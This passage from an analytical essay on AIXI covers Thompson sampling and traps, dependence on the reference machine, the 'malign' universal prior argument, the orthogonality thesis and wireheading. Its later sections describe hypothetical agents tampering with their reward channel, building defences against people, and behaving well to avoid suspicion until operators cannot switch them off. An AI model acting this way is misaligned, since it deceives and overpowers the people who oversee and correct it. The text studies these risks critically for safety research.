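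If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, its rewards are lower than expected and that environment loses weight. If it draws one that is too pessimistic, the best policy for that environment may never expose the error. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it or one much like it, and then earns more than it would earn in the pessimistic environments. In the long run, both kinds of error lose their influence. The agent still occasionally makes bad mistakes, with a probability that tends to zero, so it does not meet the strict standard.

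In the two-button world where C has the code 11, the shares are 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C, and AIXI never presses R. A Thompson sampler draws B a quarter of the time, so it eventually presses R. If B is true, it learns to earn 1 at every step, twice as much as AIXI. If C is true, it never earns anything again but still counts as asymptotically optimal, like AIQI in a similar trap. Leike concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to Toby Ord.

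Thompson sampling can also be wasteful where there are no traps. Suppose a machine has 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. AIXI with a moderate discount pulls the first lever every time, and over 100 pulls it gets 1 less in total than it would by always pulling the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 of the other levers before it finds the best one, and gets about 50 less.

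Leike shows that if an environment always lets the agent recover from mistakes and the discount is well behaved, the sampler's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. This guarantee covers only the limit, so it allows any finite number of bad steps, and a bad prior can worsen the sampler's performance for a long time. For example, the universal mixture is itself a member of the class, and if the prior gives it nearly all the weight, the sampler behaves like AIXI most of the time.

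### Whether natural machines avoid the problem

A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but the reply helps only if someone can define "natural". One proposal is to accept a machine only if short translators exist between it and an ordinary machine *U*, in both directions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives upper bounds on the number of extra bits needed, leaving out constants:

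| Machine | To run it on *U* | To run *U* on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) | *m* |
| Dogmatic | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Disables AIXI*tl* | *K*(*U*) + *K*(arithmetic) | 0 |

The test works well against the indifferent machine, on which an agent with a lifetime of a billion steps would need programs a billion bits longer. It does little against the dogmatic machine, which makes ordinary programs only 7 bits longer when ε = 0.01 and has a short description itself if π is a simple policy. The machine that disables AIXI*tl* does not make ordinary programs any longer. Someone also has to choose *U* before measuring the translators, so the problem of choosing a machine remains.

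In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine. He considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, given the lengths of the programs that translate between them, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines that could serve as a neutral starting point. He found that no such distribution exists.

A better defence relies on symmetry. A program that punishes the agent for departing from π has a twin that rewards it for doing so, and on most machines the two should have similar lengths. In the three-step example, a twin of C would give a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has pressed R. If the twin has the same share as C, AIXI tries R again, however large that share is. A strongly dogmatic prior must therefore give the punishing program a larger share than its twin, which is unlikely to happen by accident. This does not prove that every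 natural machine is safe, since the earlier table shows how much a difference of two bits can matter. Nor does it affect Orseau's result, which holds on every machine.

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its reference machine. Six years later, he and Leike called it a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. Hutter had also mentioned an "easy way out", which is to regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as any Bayesian method is once one accepts its prior. AIXI is still optimal relative to its prior, but this doesn't show whether the prior is a good one.

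### Reasoners inside the prior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior is "malign" even if nobody has tampered with the machine. The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses his argument and several possible repairs. In its example, people ask a predictor based on the universal prior what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and plan to act on the answer.

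Some programs that fit the data so far may simulate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that somebody might be using the universal prior, and that programs like the one that runs their universe affect the resulting forecasts. If they control the part of their universe that the program prints, they can copy the real data to keep their program's weight, then print something else when the forecast matters, such as a message that manipulates its readers.

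The beings' program would have to be shorter than the honest program to outweigh it. The honest program must specify the laws of our universe and then pick out one sensor within it, which could take many bits. The beings can instead reason that people would use such a predictor for important decisions, and concentrate on data of that kind. The post calls this an "anthropic update" and notes that Solomonoff induction cannot make it on its own. If the update made the beings' program 10 bits shorter than the honest one, their program would have about 1,000 times the weight.

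The bound on Solomonoff's total prediction error does not rule this out, because one large error at a critical moment is enough to cause it. In a world with traps, the consequences may be permanent.

A natural response is to build the anthropic update into the predictor, so that the honest hypothesis benefits from it too. The post objects that distant civilisations could then build many predictors of the same design and feed them the same data up to the crucial moment, so they would control most predictors with that history. They could even use real planets that resemble Earth, so being able to tell simulations from reality would not help.

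The predictor might then give more weight to places with more influence over the universe, since the original Earth presumably has more than any copy. But its designers would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the civilisations could exploit any error. The post is pessimistic about this approach and reports that Christiano was too.

Penalising long computations seems more promising, because simulating a universe to predict one sensor takes a great deal of computation. According to the post, this probably would not be enough, since a program could reason about what such beings would do without simulating them in detail. One commenter asks how the program could determine which message to print without running the simulation. This is a good objection if the message depends on the details of how the beings think, but a weaker one if any competent reasoner would choose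 much the same message.

Another commenter suggests that the agent should be cautious whenever hypotheses with substantial weight make conflicting predictions. The manipulative programs cannot differ from the honest one all the time, because each disagreement that the data settle counts against them. But they can make the same predictions as the honest one until very late, so a long record of good forecasts does not protect against them.

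The argument is weakest in comparing the length of the honest program with that of its rival. The post estimates neither length, and a difference of a few dozen bits would make the danger overwhelming or negligible, depending on which program is shorter. The beings would also have to guess which reference machine the predictor uses. A natural machine would be easier to guess than an arbitrary one, but it might also protect AIXI from dogmatic priors.

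## Reward as the only final value: AIXI as a mind unlike ours

The reference machine affects AIXI's beliefs and therefore its actions, but AIXI has the same aim on every machine. That aim comes from one bracket in the equation, the sum of future rewards. Reward is AIXI's only final value, meaning the only thing it pursues for its own sake. Anything else it values is instrumental, pursued only as a means to reward.

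### What the equation leaves out

Nothing else in the equation favours one outcome over another. The weights depend only on program length, so a world in which the cat starves gets the same weight as one in which it thrives if their programs are equally long. To give AIXI sympathy as a final value, one would have to add a term for the welfare of others to the equation.

Suppose that AIXI controls the robot vacuum cleaner. The owner is part of the environment, like the sofa, and her distress affects AIXI's choices only if it affects the reward. With enough reading, AIXI could predict how a moral philosopher would finish a sentence, since the words are percepts like any others. But a sound moral argument changes AIXI's actions only if it changes the reward AIXI expects from them.

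AIXI also doesn't get bored. If the agent in the two-button world knows that pressing R always gives a reward of 1, it keeps pressing R until its lifetime ends, because the billionth press adds as much to its total reward as the first.

AIXI can still behave in ways that look like curiosity or fear, as a means to reward. With three steps left, it tries the action R to find out what R does. When program C, under which R ends all later rewards, has a quarter of the weight, AIXI does not try R. An observer might call the first agent curious and the second frightened, but predictions of what either does next based on those words would be wrong.

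With one step left, AIXI presses L. A curious person might press R, since it is the last chance to find out.

AIXI's apparent fear is just as unreliable. Suppose that L gives 1/10 in all three programs instead of 1/2, and that ten steps remain. Always pressing L now earns a total of 1. Pressing R first earns 10 with probability 1/4, 0.9 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4, for an expected total of 2.95. AIXI therefore presses R at once, even though the trap is as likely and as permanent as before, because it has less reward to lose.

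In practice, whether AIXI is helpful matters more than whether it shares its owner's values. If the owner gives a reward whenever she is pleased, AIXI will learn to please her. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live alongside robots on similar terms, since robots that obey the law and trade for what they want need not share anyone's values. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that this arrangement fails once a machine is far more powerful than people. Such a machine could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would not need anything people could offer in exchange.

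### A mind outside the human range

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox made a general case against picturing artificial minds as human ones. In the abstract of their 2012 chapter, reproduced in *Three new papers on AI risk*, they claim that humanity "occupies only a tiny portion of the design space of possible minds". *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* similarly pictures all humans as a small dot inside a large sphere. It says the dot is small because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another.

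Yampolskiy and Fox looked for powerful optimisers without human traits. Evolution designs organisms without foresight, and markets coordinate production without a plan, but neither is a general intelligence. Their extreme case was AIXI, an agent that is extremely good at reaching its goal and has almost no other properties.

The space of possible agents is large. With two actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of ten steps, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 different records of percepts, so there are 2<sup>1023</sup> policies, a number with 308 digits. Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge that most of them achieve very little. The size of the space is no evidence of which designs people will build, because engineers do not pick policies at random.

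AIXI is more useful as a counterexample. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* points out that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. AIXI refutes the claim that every general intelligence must feel sympathy or get bored, provided one accepts AIXI as intelligent. AIXI does not show that most intelligent agents lack these traits, or that the first ones people build will. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that early systems might partly copy the human mind. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, later denied that humans are general intelligences, which would make them an even poorer guide to general intelligence.

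The LessWrong wiki's article on AIXI adds that a property either follows from AIXI's equations or does not. Fox, in *AI Risk*, lists the article among his own writings, so it is not an independent endorsement, but the point is sound. People arguing about AIXI have to point to a term in the equation, rather than appeal to what it would surely feel, as they could with a human-like robot. But the user has to fill in parts of the equation, so it doesn't settle every question by itself. Whether AIXI ever presses R, for example, can be derived only after someone has chosen a reference machine and a horizon.

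*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) calls this kind of analysis "exploratory engineering", Eric Drexler's term for the study of devices that physical law allows but nobody can yet build. In 1959, for instance, Richard Feynman argued that known physics would let someone write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard want similar foresight for AI safety. Testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist, whereas a mathematical model can expose a problem that a whole class of future agents would share.

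The comparison with physics is generous, because Feynman could rely on laws that every device has to obey, whereas no law requires future AI systems to maximise reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that they stretch Drexler's definition and that their models may never lead to useful designs. Their conclusions therefore describe only what an agent with the structure they model would do if somebody built one.

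### From AIXI to almost any goal

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects it with David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a system to acquire good goals just by becoming smarter.

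In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI to argue that a sufficiently intelligent being would not have to behave morally. He cites several arguments for the opposite view, including Alan Gewirth's 1978 argument that every agent must, to be consistent, respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being.

Armstrong first narrows the thesis, which he considers false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent cannot function if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material. He therefore leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. For the rest, he claims only that highly intelligent agents with those goals can exist. He does not claim that they are likely, or that an agent's goals stay the same as it becomes more intelligent. His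 argument from AIXI then runs roughly as follows:

1. Any goal that someone can measure can be paired with a reward signal, which is high when the agent brings about the desired state of the world and low when it does not.
2. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of reward, whatever the signal stands for.
3. So for every such goal there is, in theory, a supremely intelligent agent that pursues it.
4. An agent like this, with all its impossible resources, could set out to design an AI that fits into our world and pursues the same goal.
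5. It would choose the most effective design, and this design is a highly intelligent agent that can physically exist.

The equation supports the idea behind the second step, because AIXI's beliefs and planning do not depend on what the bracket contains. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention more general variants that maximise a utility function *u* of the agent's actions and percepts. In the notation used earlier, the first action of such a variant is

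$$a_1:=\arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\;\xi(e_1\ldots e_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m)$$

In the original two-button world, without program C, consider a variant that prefers low rewards and counts each reward *r* as 1 − *r*. With three steps left, it values pressing R first at 7/3 and pressing L first at 2. It therefore starts with R, as AIXI does, and then does the opposite:

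| Agent | First press | If R gives 1 | If R gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | R | Stays with R | Switches to L |
| Variant with 1 − *r* | R | Switches to L | Stays with R |

Given the same history, the two agents have the same beliefs and use the same planning method. Neither is more intelligent in any ordinary sense.

Armstrong's claim that AIXI is the best possible agent is too strong, however, because a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. His argument requires only that each goal have one highly capable agent, and an agent that already knew its environment would do as well as any agent could. Armstrong describes something close to this, a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it.

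The most original part of the argument is the step from the impossible designer to the possible design. Only the design has to be possible. Similarly, if a machine with unlimited computing power found a short winning line in chess, any beginner could play it.

But the argument assumes that a good design exists for every goal. If every design that fits into our world were bad at pursuing some goal, the designer would return the least bad one. The most effective design might also not be intelligent. A designer that could foresee everything in our world might produce a list of the right moves, much as a table of AIXI's responses can score almost as well as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure. Getting an intelligent agent requires asking for a design that works in many different situations, which is how Armstrong defines artificial intelligence.

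Armstrong supports the argument by describing what a critic would have to accept. The critic would have to believe that, for some goal, a human society with a million years, huge resources and strong motivation would fail to design an efficient AI that pursues it, and that no training or evolution could produce one either. The critic would also have to believe that a wealthy and highly motivated society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. This last consequence is the most persuasive because it concerns real people rather than an agent that cannot exist.

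### What an impossible agent can prove

Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude AIXI itself from exploratory engineering because it is incomputable. They use variants that a computer could run with finite resources, and they state that their results do not depend on infinite computation. AIXI's incomputability is therefore not an objection to those results, but other conclusions drawn from AIXI need checking one by one, because it lacks some traits only because it has unlimited computing power.

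People overvalue what they already own, a bias economists call the endowment effect. Yampolskiy and Fox trace such biases to mental shortcuts that save effort. AIXI does not need shortcuts, but an agent with limited resources might need similar ones. It may also need curiosity, since the Monte Carlo approximation, unlike AIXI, needed a separate rule for exploring. Something like boredom might also help a limited agent by stopping it from spending all its time on one approach.

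AIXI*tl* and the Monte Carlo agent need less computing power than AIXI but have no more sympathy, because considering fewer programs or searching less deeply does not change what an agent is rewarded for. The Monte Carlo agent, which runs on real computers, also gives modest evidence for orthogonality. It used the same learning and planning methods to play tic-tac-toe, poker and Pac-Man, and only the settings, the percepts and the source of the reward changed. This shows that ability and goals can be separate in a machine that can be built, but not that orthogonality holds at high levels of intelligence.

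*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theory assumes this separation from the start. What an organism learns, by contrast, depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Similarly, even AIXI may never learn what R does if L already gives enough reward. Its knowledge therefore depends on its goal, though its ability to learn does not. The objection describes how intelligence arose on Earth, and could matter a great deal for predicting what a particular process will produce. But Armstrong's claim is about what can exist, so refuting it would require showing that no efficient agent could keep the two separate.

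In another respect, AIXI is too idealised to settle the dispute. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and could revise them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies with the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, so it rejects the change. Yampolskiy and Fox use the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence would not undergo a "Kantian shift" towards morality unless it already had a higher-order goal that favoured changing its goals.

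AIXI never faces this choice because its equation is not part of the environment, so none of its actions can change what the bracket adds up. Since AIXI keeps its goal only because the model separates the two, we can't infer that a machine able to rewrite itself would do the same. The separation also removes the known exceptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which could make sense when other agents respond to the goals it has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents counterexamples that also depend on the environment. These are evidence against a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment, but not against a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in some environment.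 The first three steps of Armstrong's argument support only the weak version, since they allow any environment that supplies the right reward.

### Human choices inside the model

A critic may also doubt that AIXI is as free of human psychology as its defenders suggest, and argue that its motivation resembles a rat's. Reinforcement learning takes much of its vocabulary from experiments on animals. The psychologist Edward Thorndike held in 1911 that an animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before something satisfying happened. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare some agents that resemble AIXI to the laboratory rats of the 1950s that pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains, even when this meant not eating.

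Thorndike's animals repeat actions that have already worked, whereas AIXI can choose an action that has never earned a reward, because it has calculated what the action may lead to. AIXI's definition also assumes that one number can express everything an agent pursues, which is a bigger commitment than borrowing the vocabulary of reward. Because the definition assumes this without arguing for it, AIXI offers no argument against the view that a mind can have several aims with no common scale.

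People also have to choose AIXI's actions, percepts, lifetime and reference machine, and decide what earns a reward. How human its behaviour is depends on its reward and circumstances, so these choices can make it behave in very human ways. If its reward depended reliably on its owner's well-being, AIXI would look after her. This is consistent with the claim that sympathy is not part of its intelligence, because the designer would have supplied the concern for her through the reward.

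Humans also chose the standard by which AIXI counts as intelligent. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of artificial general intelligence contain many incompatible values and assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But it denies that any single number can measure this ability without arbitrariness. If one agent excels at chess and another at conversation, their ranking depends on how the two skills are weighted. Legg and Hutter's weighting depends on the reference machine.

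This makes it doubtful that intelligence is a single scale that could be independent of goals. Armstrong can avoid most of the problem, because he calls an AI superhuman only if it exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks. An agent that good would rank above people under nearly any reasonable weighting, so we don't need to measure its intelligence exactly to ask which goals it could have.

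### Rewarding a goal and having it

The most serious problem with Armstrong's use of AIXI is the first step, which substitutes a reward signal for a goal. Armstrong treats an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

Suppose that AIXI receives a reward of 1 whenever a camera shows a tub of ice cream. From many starting positions, it will make ice cream. But if a photograph of a tub is within reach, it may hold that up to the camera instead, and it might seize the source of the reward if it could. The reward is the outcome that stays the same across these starting positions, so by Armstrong's own test, reward is the goal. Strictly, his first three steps show that great intelligence can go with one goal, maximising reward, in environments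 that reward very different things. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle difficulties, and sets them aside.

Replacing the rewards with a utility function *u* of the history does not solve the problem, because the history contains only actions and percepts. If *u* counts images of ice cream, for example, a photograph of ice cream can still raise its value.

Armstrong offers another construction for human-level AIs. Because people will do almost anything with a gun to their heads, one could build an AI from a threatened agent and a simple "gun wielder" that checks progress towards a given goal. The whole system might then count as having that goal, even though the threatened agent wants only to survive. This works only as long as the agent cannot fool the gun wielder. Armstrong adds that a humanlike agent would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages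 sometimes come to side with their captors. AIXI has no such tendency, even if people do, and the point of using AIXI was to avoid relying on human psychology.

A more promising repair is to define the utility function over the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe this as part of Hibbard's approach to wireheading. For AIXI, it would mean looking inside each program *q* and counting the ice cream in the world it simulates. A photograph would then not count, as long as the agent's model distinguished it from real ice cream. But some programs simulate particles, while others produce the same percepts in completely different ways, and the function has to assign a value to all of them. The existence of a suitable function is enough to show that such an agent can exist, but somebody would have to write the function down to build one.

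Armstrong's best reply uses neither AIXI nor a reward signal. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level agent that really wants ice cream consulted the oracle before every decision, the pair would pursue ice cream with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies that such a pair is possible would have to claim that only agents with certain goals can get accurate predictions. The argument covers only goals that some human-level agent could have, but Armstrong points out that humans alone have included saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists.

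## What AIXI would do about the source of its reward

The human-level agent in Armstrong's last example wants the ice cream itself. If somebody rewards AIXI for making ice cream, AIXI values only the reward and may find a shorter way to get it. Researchers say an agent is wireheading when it takes over the source of the reward to get more of it, instead of doing what the reward was for. The term alludes to rats that stimulated their own brains through a wire.

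### The number and what it stands for

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Hutter, splits the reward into two quantities. The inner reward *ř* is the true value of the environment's state *s*, and the observed reward *r* is the number that reaches the agent:

$$r=d_s(\check r),\qquad \check r=u^*(s)$$

The function *d*<sub>*s*</sub> stands for whatever happens to the number on its way. If nobody interferes, it returns the number unchanged. If the agent has set its sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 for every inner reward.

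For the robot vacuum cleaner, the inner reward is the dust in the bin, and the observed reward is the number its control program reads. The bracketed sum in AIXI's equation includes only observed rewards. AIXI may correctly predict that the floor will stay dirty once it alters the sensor, but this prediction does not lower the sum, so it does not count against the plan.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

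Suppose the owner now gives the rewards by hand. She presses a button on a remote control whenever she sees a clean floor, and each press sends a reward of 1. For months, every reward has followed both a clean floor and a press of the button.

Two programs fit this record. In Task, the reward is 1 exactly when the floor is clean, and in Button, it is 1 exactly when something presses the button. Their predictions differ only in situations that have not yet occurred, such as the vacuum cleaner running over the remote control in a dirty room.

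AIXI pursues reward under either program, so choosing between them is a question of fact. The signal does come from the button, and AIXI gives Button more weight as it understands the flat better. It can rule out Task without an experiment if the owner accidentally sits on the remote control while the floor is dirty, because the reward arrives anyway.

Without such an accident, AIXI has to decide whether a test is worthwhile. Say that cleaning earns 0.8 per step on average, because the floor is not clean at every step, and write *b* for Button's share of the weight. Running over the button in a dirty room earns 1 at every step if Button is true. If Task is true, it earns nothing once, and the agent goes back to cleaning. With *n* steps left, trying the button is worth

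$$b\,n+(1-b)\times 0.8\,(n-1)$$

and cleaning is worth 0.8*n*. Trying is better whenever *n* is greater than 4(1 − *b*)/*b*. If the two programs have equal shares, five remaining steps are enough.

### The delusion box

The best-known formal treatment of the problem, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), also lets the agent alter its own inputs. It splits the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" between the inner environment and the agent. One part of each action goes to the inner environment as usual. The other part is a program that the box runs on the next observation before passing it to the agent. At the start, the box changes nothing.

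They gave the box to four agents built like AIXI, which differ in what they maximise and in how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (includes AIXI) | Reward | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
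| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the environments it rules out | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1. Ring and Orseau estimate when it will start. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence and *r̄* its expected reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum of 1 in every world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

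$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an ordinary reward of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83. This is a cautious upper limit, and an agent that can recover from a failed attempt may start at a much lower probability, as in the button example.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay. If the goal would take 20 steps of real work but a 3-step observation sequence would satisfy the goal's definition, the agent uses the box once the box's probability exceeds 2<sup>−17</sup>, or about 1 in 131,000. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can always predict.

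The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, wants observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The output of a program it wrote itself rules out none of the environments that contain a box, so it has to observe the inner environment to narrow these down. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave the same way.

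In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argues that such an agent may prefer the real environment if the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability. A box with a good source of random numbers might attract the agent, because each unpredictable bit rules out programs whether or not it reveals anything about the world. This agent could therefore keep watching a television showing static, which AIXI would leave.

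Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) stresses that these are not complete proofs. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is still hard to reject if one accepts its premise that the agent has already explored enough to consider the box likely.

They compare the use of the box with human drug use, but note that the reinforcement-learning agent alters only its reward, so it can still see and reason. A vacuum cleaner that had taken over its reward, for example, would still notice its owner coming to repair it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can no longer see what is happening around them.

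### Replacing the person who gives the reward

According to a LessWrong wiki entry (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before the delusion box was introduced that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that a reward maximiser would seek to replace human rewarders because they are unreliable. The vacuum cleaner's owner sleeps, goes on holiday and sometimes fails to notice a clean floor, whereas a brick would keep the button pressed all the time. If she pressed the button at every step, AIXI would have no reason to prefer the brick, but the reward would no longer depend on cleaning. She has to withhold some rewards to teach AIXI anything, and AIXI could gain those rewards by taking over the button.

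Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the argument in 2022 in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen and Hutter summarise it in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads.

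Past rewards have matched both the box's display and the camera's reading. The agent can test which one future rewards will match by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. From then on, it works only to raise the camera's reading.

Holding up the paper harms nobody, but the agent becomes dangerous when it then protects its new source of reward. With more energy, the agent can always further reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or human interference damages the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and that people would lose.

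Even a small reduction in risk can make a fortress worth building for AIXI. Suppose the camera has one chance in a thousand of breaking before it has delivered any reward, and a fortress lowers this to one in ten thousand. Over Hutter's example lifetime of 2³² steps, the fortress adds about 3.9 million to the expected total reward. AIXI's equation has no other term to offset this gain, so AIXI builds the fortress unless the work would lose it more reward than that.

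Cohen and Hutter mention most of their assumptions in passing. AIXI meets some of them by definition, while others depend on how and where somebody uses it:

| Assumption | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent considers both explanations of its past rewards | By definition, since programs can compute both |
| It has no strong initial conviction that the reward follows the box | Depends on the reference machine |
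| It tests the two explanations if the test is worth its cost | By definition, through expectimax planning |
| The test risks little reward | Depends on the setting |
| The agent can interfere with its feedback and gain enough power to secure it | Depends on the setting |
| It would beat people in a direct contest | Depends on its beliefs and on whether it has a way to win |

The second assumption is plausible on an ordinary reference machine. A program that predicts AIXI's observations must already compute the camera image, so it needs few extra bits to read the reward from that image. Taking the reward directly from the box would require a separate description of the box.

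AIXI's behaviour also depends on the universal Turing machine chosen to define its prior. Under a dogmatic prior that favours honest cleaning, AIXI leaves the remote control alone for as long as cleaning earns enough reward. But the designers would have to write the honest policy in advance, and AIXI would only follow it, not improve on it.

The last assumption is less secure for AIXI than it sounds, because although AIXI plans perfectly relative to its beliefs, it begins with almost no knowledge of people and can fall into a trap while it learns. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by discussing "sufficiently advanced" agents, which have presumably already finished learning.

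Hutter has thus helped to argue against his own model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* already states that reinforcement learning "does not work well for generally intelligent agents", because they have an incentive to bypass the reward sensor. According to the 2022 article, humanity probably could not survive alongside a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent.

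In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of rewards the creators chose. The word "arguably" is needed because the argument would not apply if none of AIXI's actions could affect the reward channel, even through the people who operate it.

### Ignorance, cost and short horizons

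One objection is that AIXI may never discover that it can reach the channel, because it eventually stops exploring. Ring and Orseau do not answer this objection in their argument, because they assume that the agent discovers the box.

The button example shows how much the objection depends on the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose that if Task is true, the owner sees the vacuum cleaner attacking her remote control and locks it in a cupboard, which ends all reward. Trying the button is then worth *bn*, against 0.8*n* for cleaning:

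| Button's share | A failed attempt costs one step | A failed attempt ends all reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | Tries with more than 396 steps left | Never tries |
| 1/10 | Tries with more than 36 steps left | Never tries |
| 1/2 | Tries with more than 4 steps left | Never tries |
| 9/10 | Always tries | Always tries |

If a failed attempt wastes only one step, AIXI needs a smaller share for Button to try the button when it has more steps left. With 2³² steps left, it tries the button even when Button's share is one in a billion. If failure is permanent, the number of steps left makes no difference, and AIXI tries the button only when Button's share is above 0.8.

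A credible threat can stop AIXI from experimenting, but AIXI can still learn by watching. It can watch the owner's thumb, and it can notice that no reward came on the day the batteries ran out, although the floor was clean. This evidence can push Button's share past 0.8 without any risky act.

The threat of punishment may also delay tampering rather than prevent it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that tampering could have bad consequences for the agent if its operators noticed. The agent's best plan therefore includes making sure they cannot switch it off or stop the tampering. Until then, the agent might behave well just to avoid suspicion, so the owner could not tell from a long record of clean floors which kind of agent she has.

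The paper also claims that the mere possibility of future tampering would create strong incentives for deception and self-preservation. The table does not support a claim that general. When the probability is low and the penalty ruinous, AIXI has no reason to try tampering and may have little reason to prepare for it.

A short horizon removes part of the incentive. An agent that counts only the next reward gains nothing from information, so it tries the button only if Button's share is above 0.8, even when a failed attempt wastes only one step. It also would not build a fortress, because the benefits would come too late to count. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could perhaps ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

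But even the most short-sighted agent runs over the button once it knows that this works and the button is in front of it. A short horizon protects against long schemes to reach the reward channel, but not against easy ones. It also makes the agent much less useful.

### Objectives other than reward

If the trouble lies in the bracketed sum of rewards in AIXI's equation, the obvious remedy is to replace it. One candidate is Hibbard's utility function, which is defined over the agent's learned model of the world and assigns value to real ice cream but not to a photograph of it.

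In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is fair about accuracy, but it doesn't solve another problem. Even if the model is perfect, someone has to write the utility function for a model that the agent may later rebuild.

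Dewey's alternative is a value learner, which avoids writing the utility function down in advance. According to the forum discussion *Value learners and wireheading*, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on its interaction history. In place of a sum of rewards, it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where *U* is a possible utility function and *h* is the complete history. A press of the button can now serve as evidence about what the owner wants. An agent that presses the button itself has learned nothing about her wishes, provided that *P* takes account of who pressed it.

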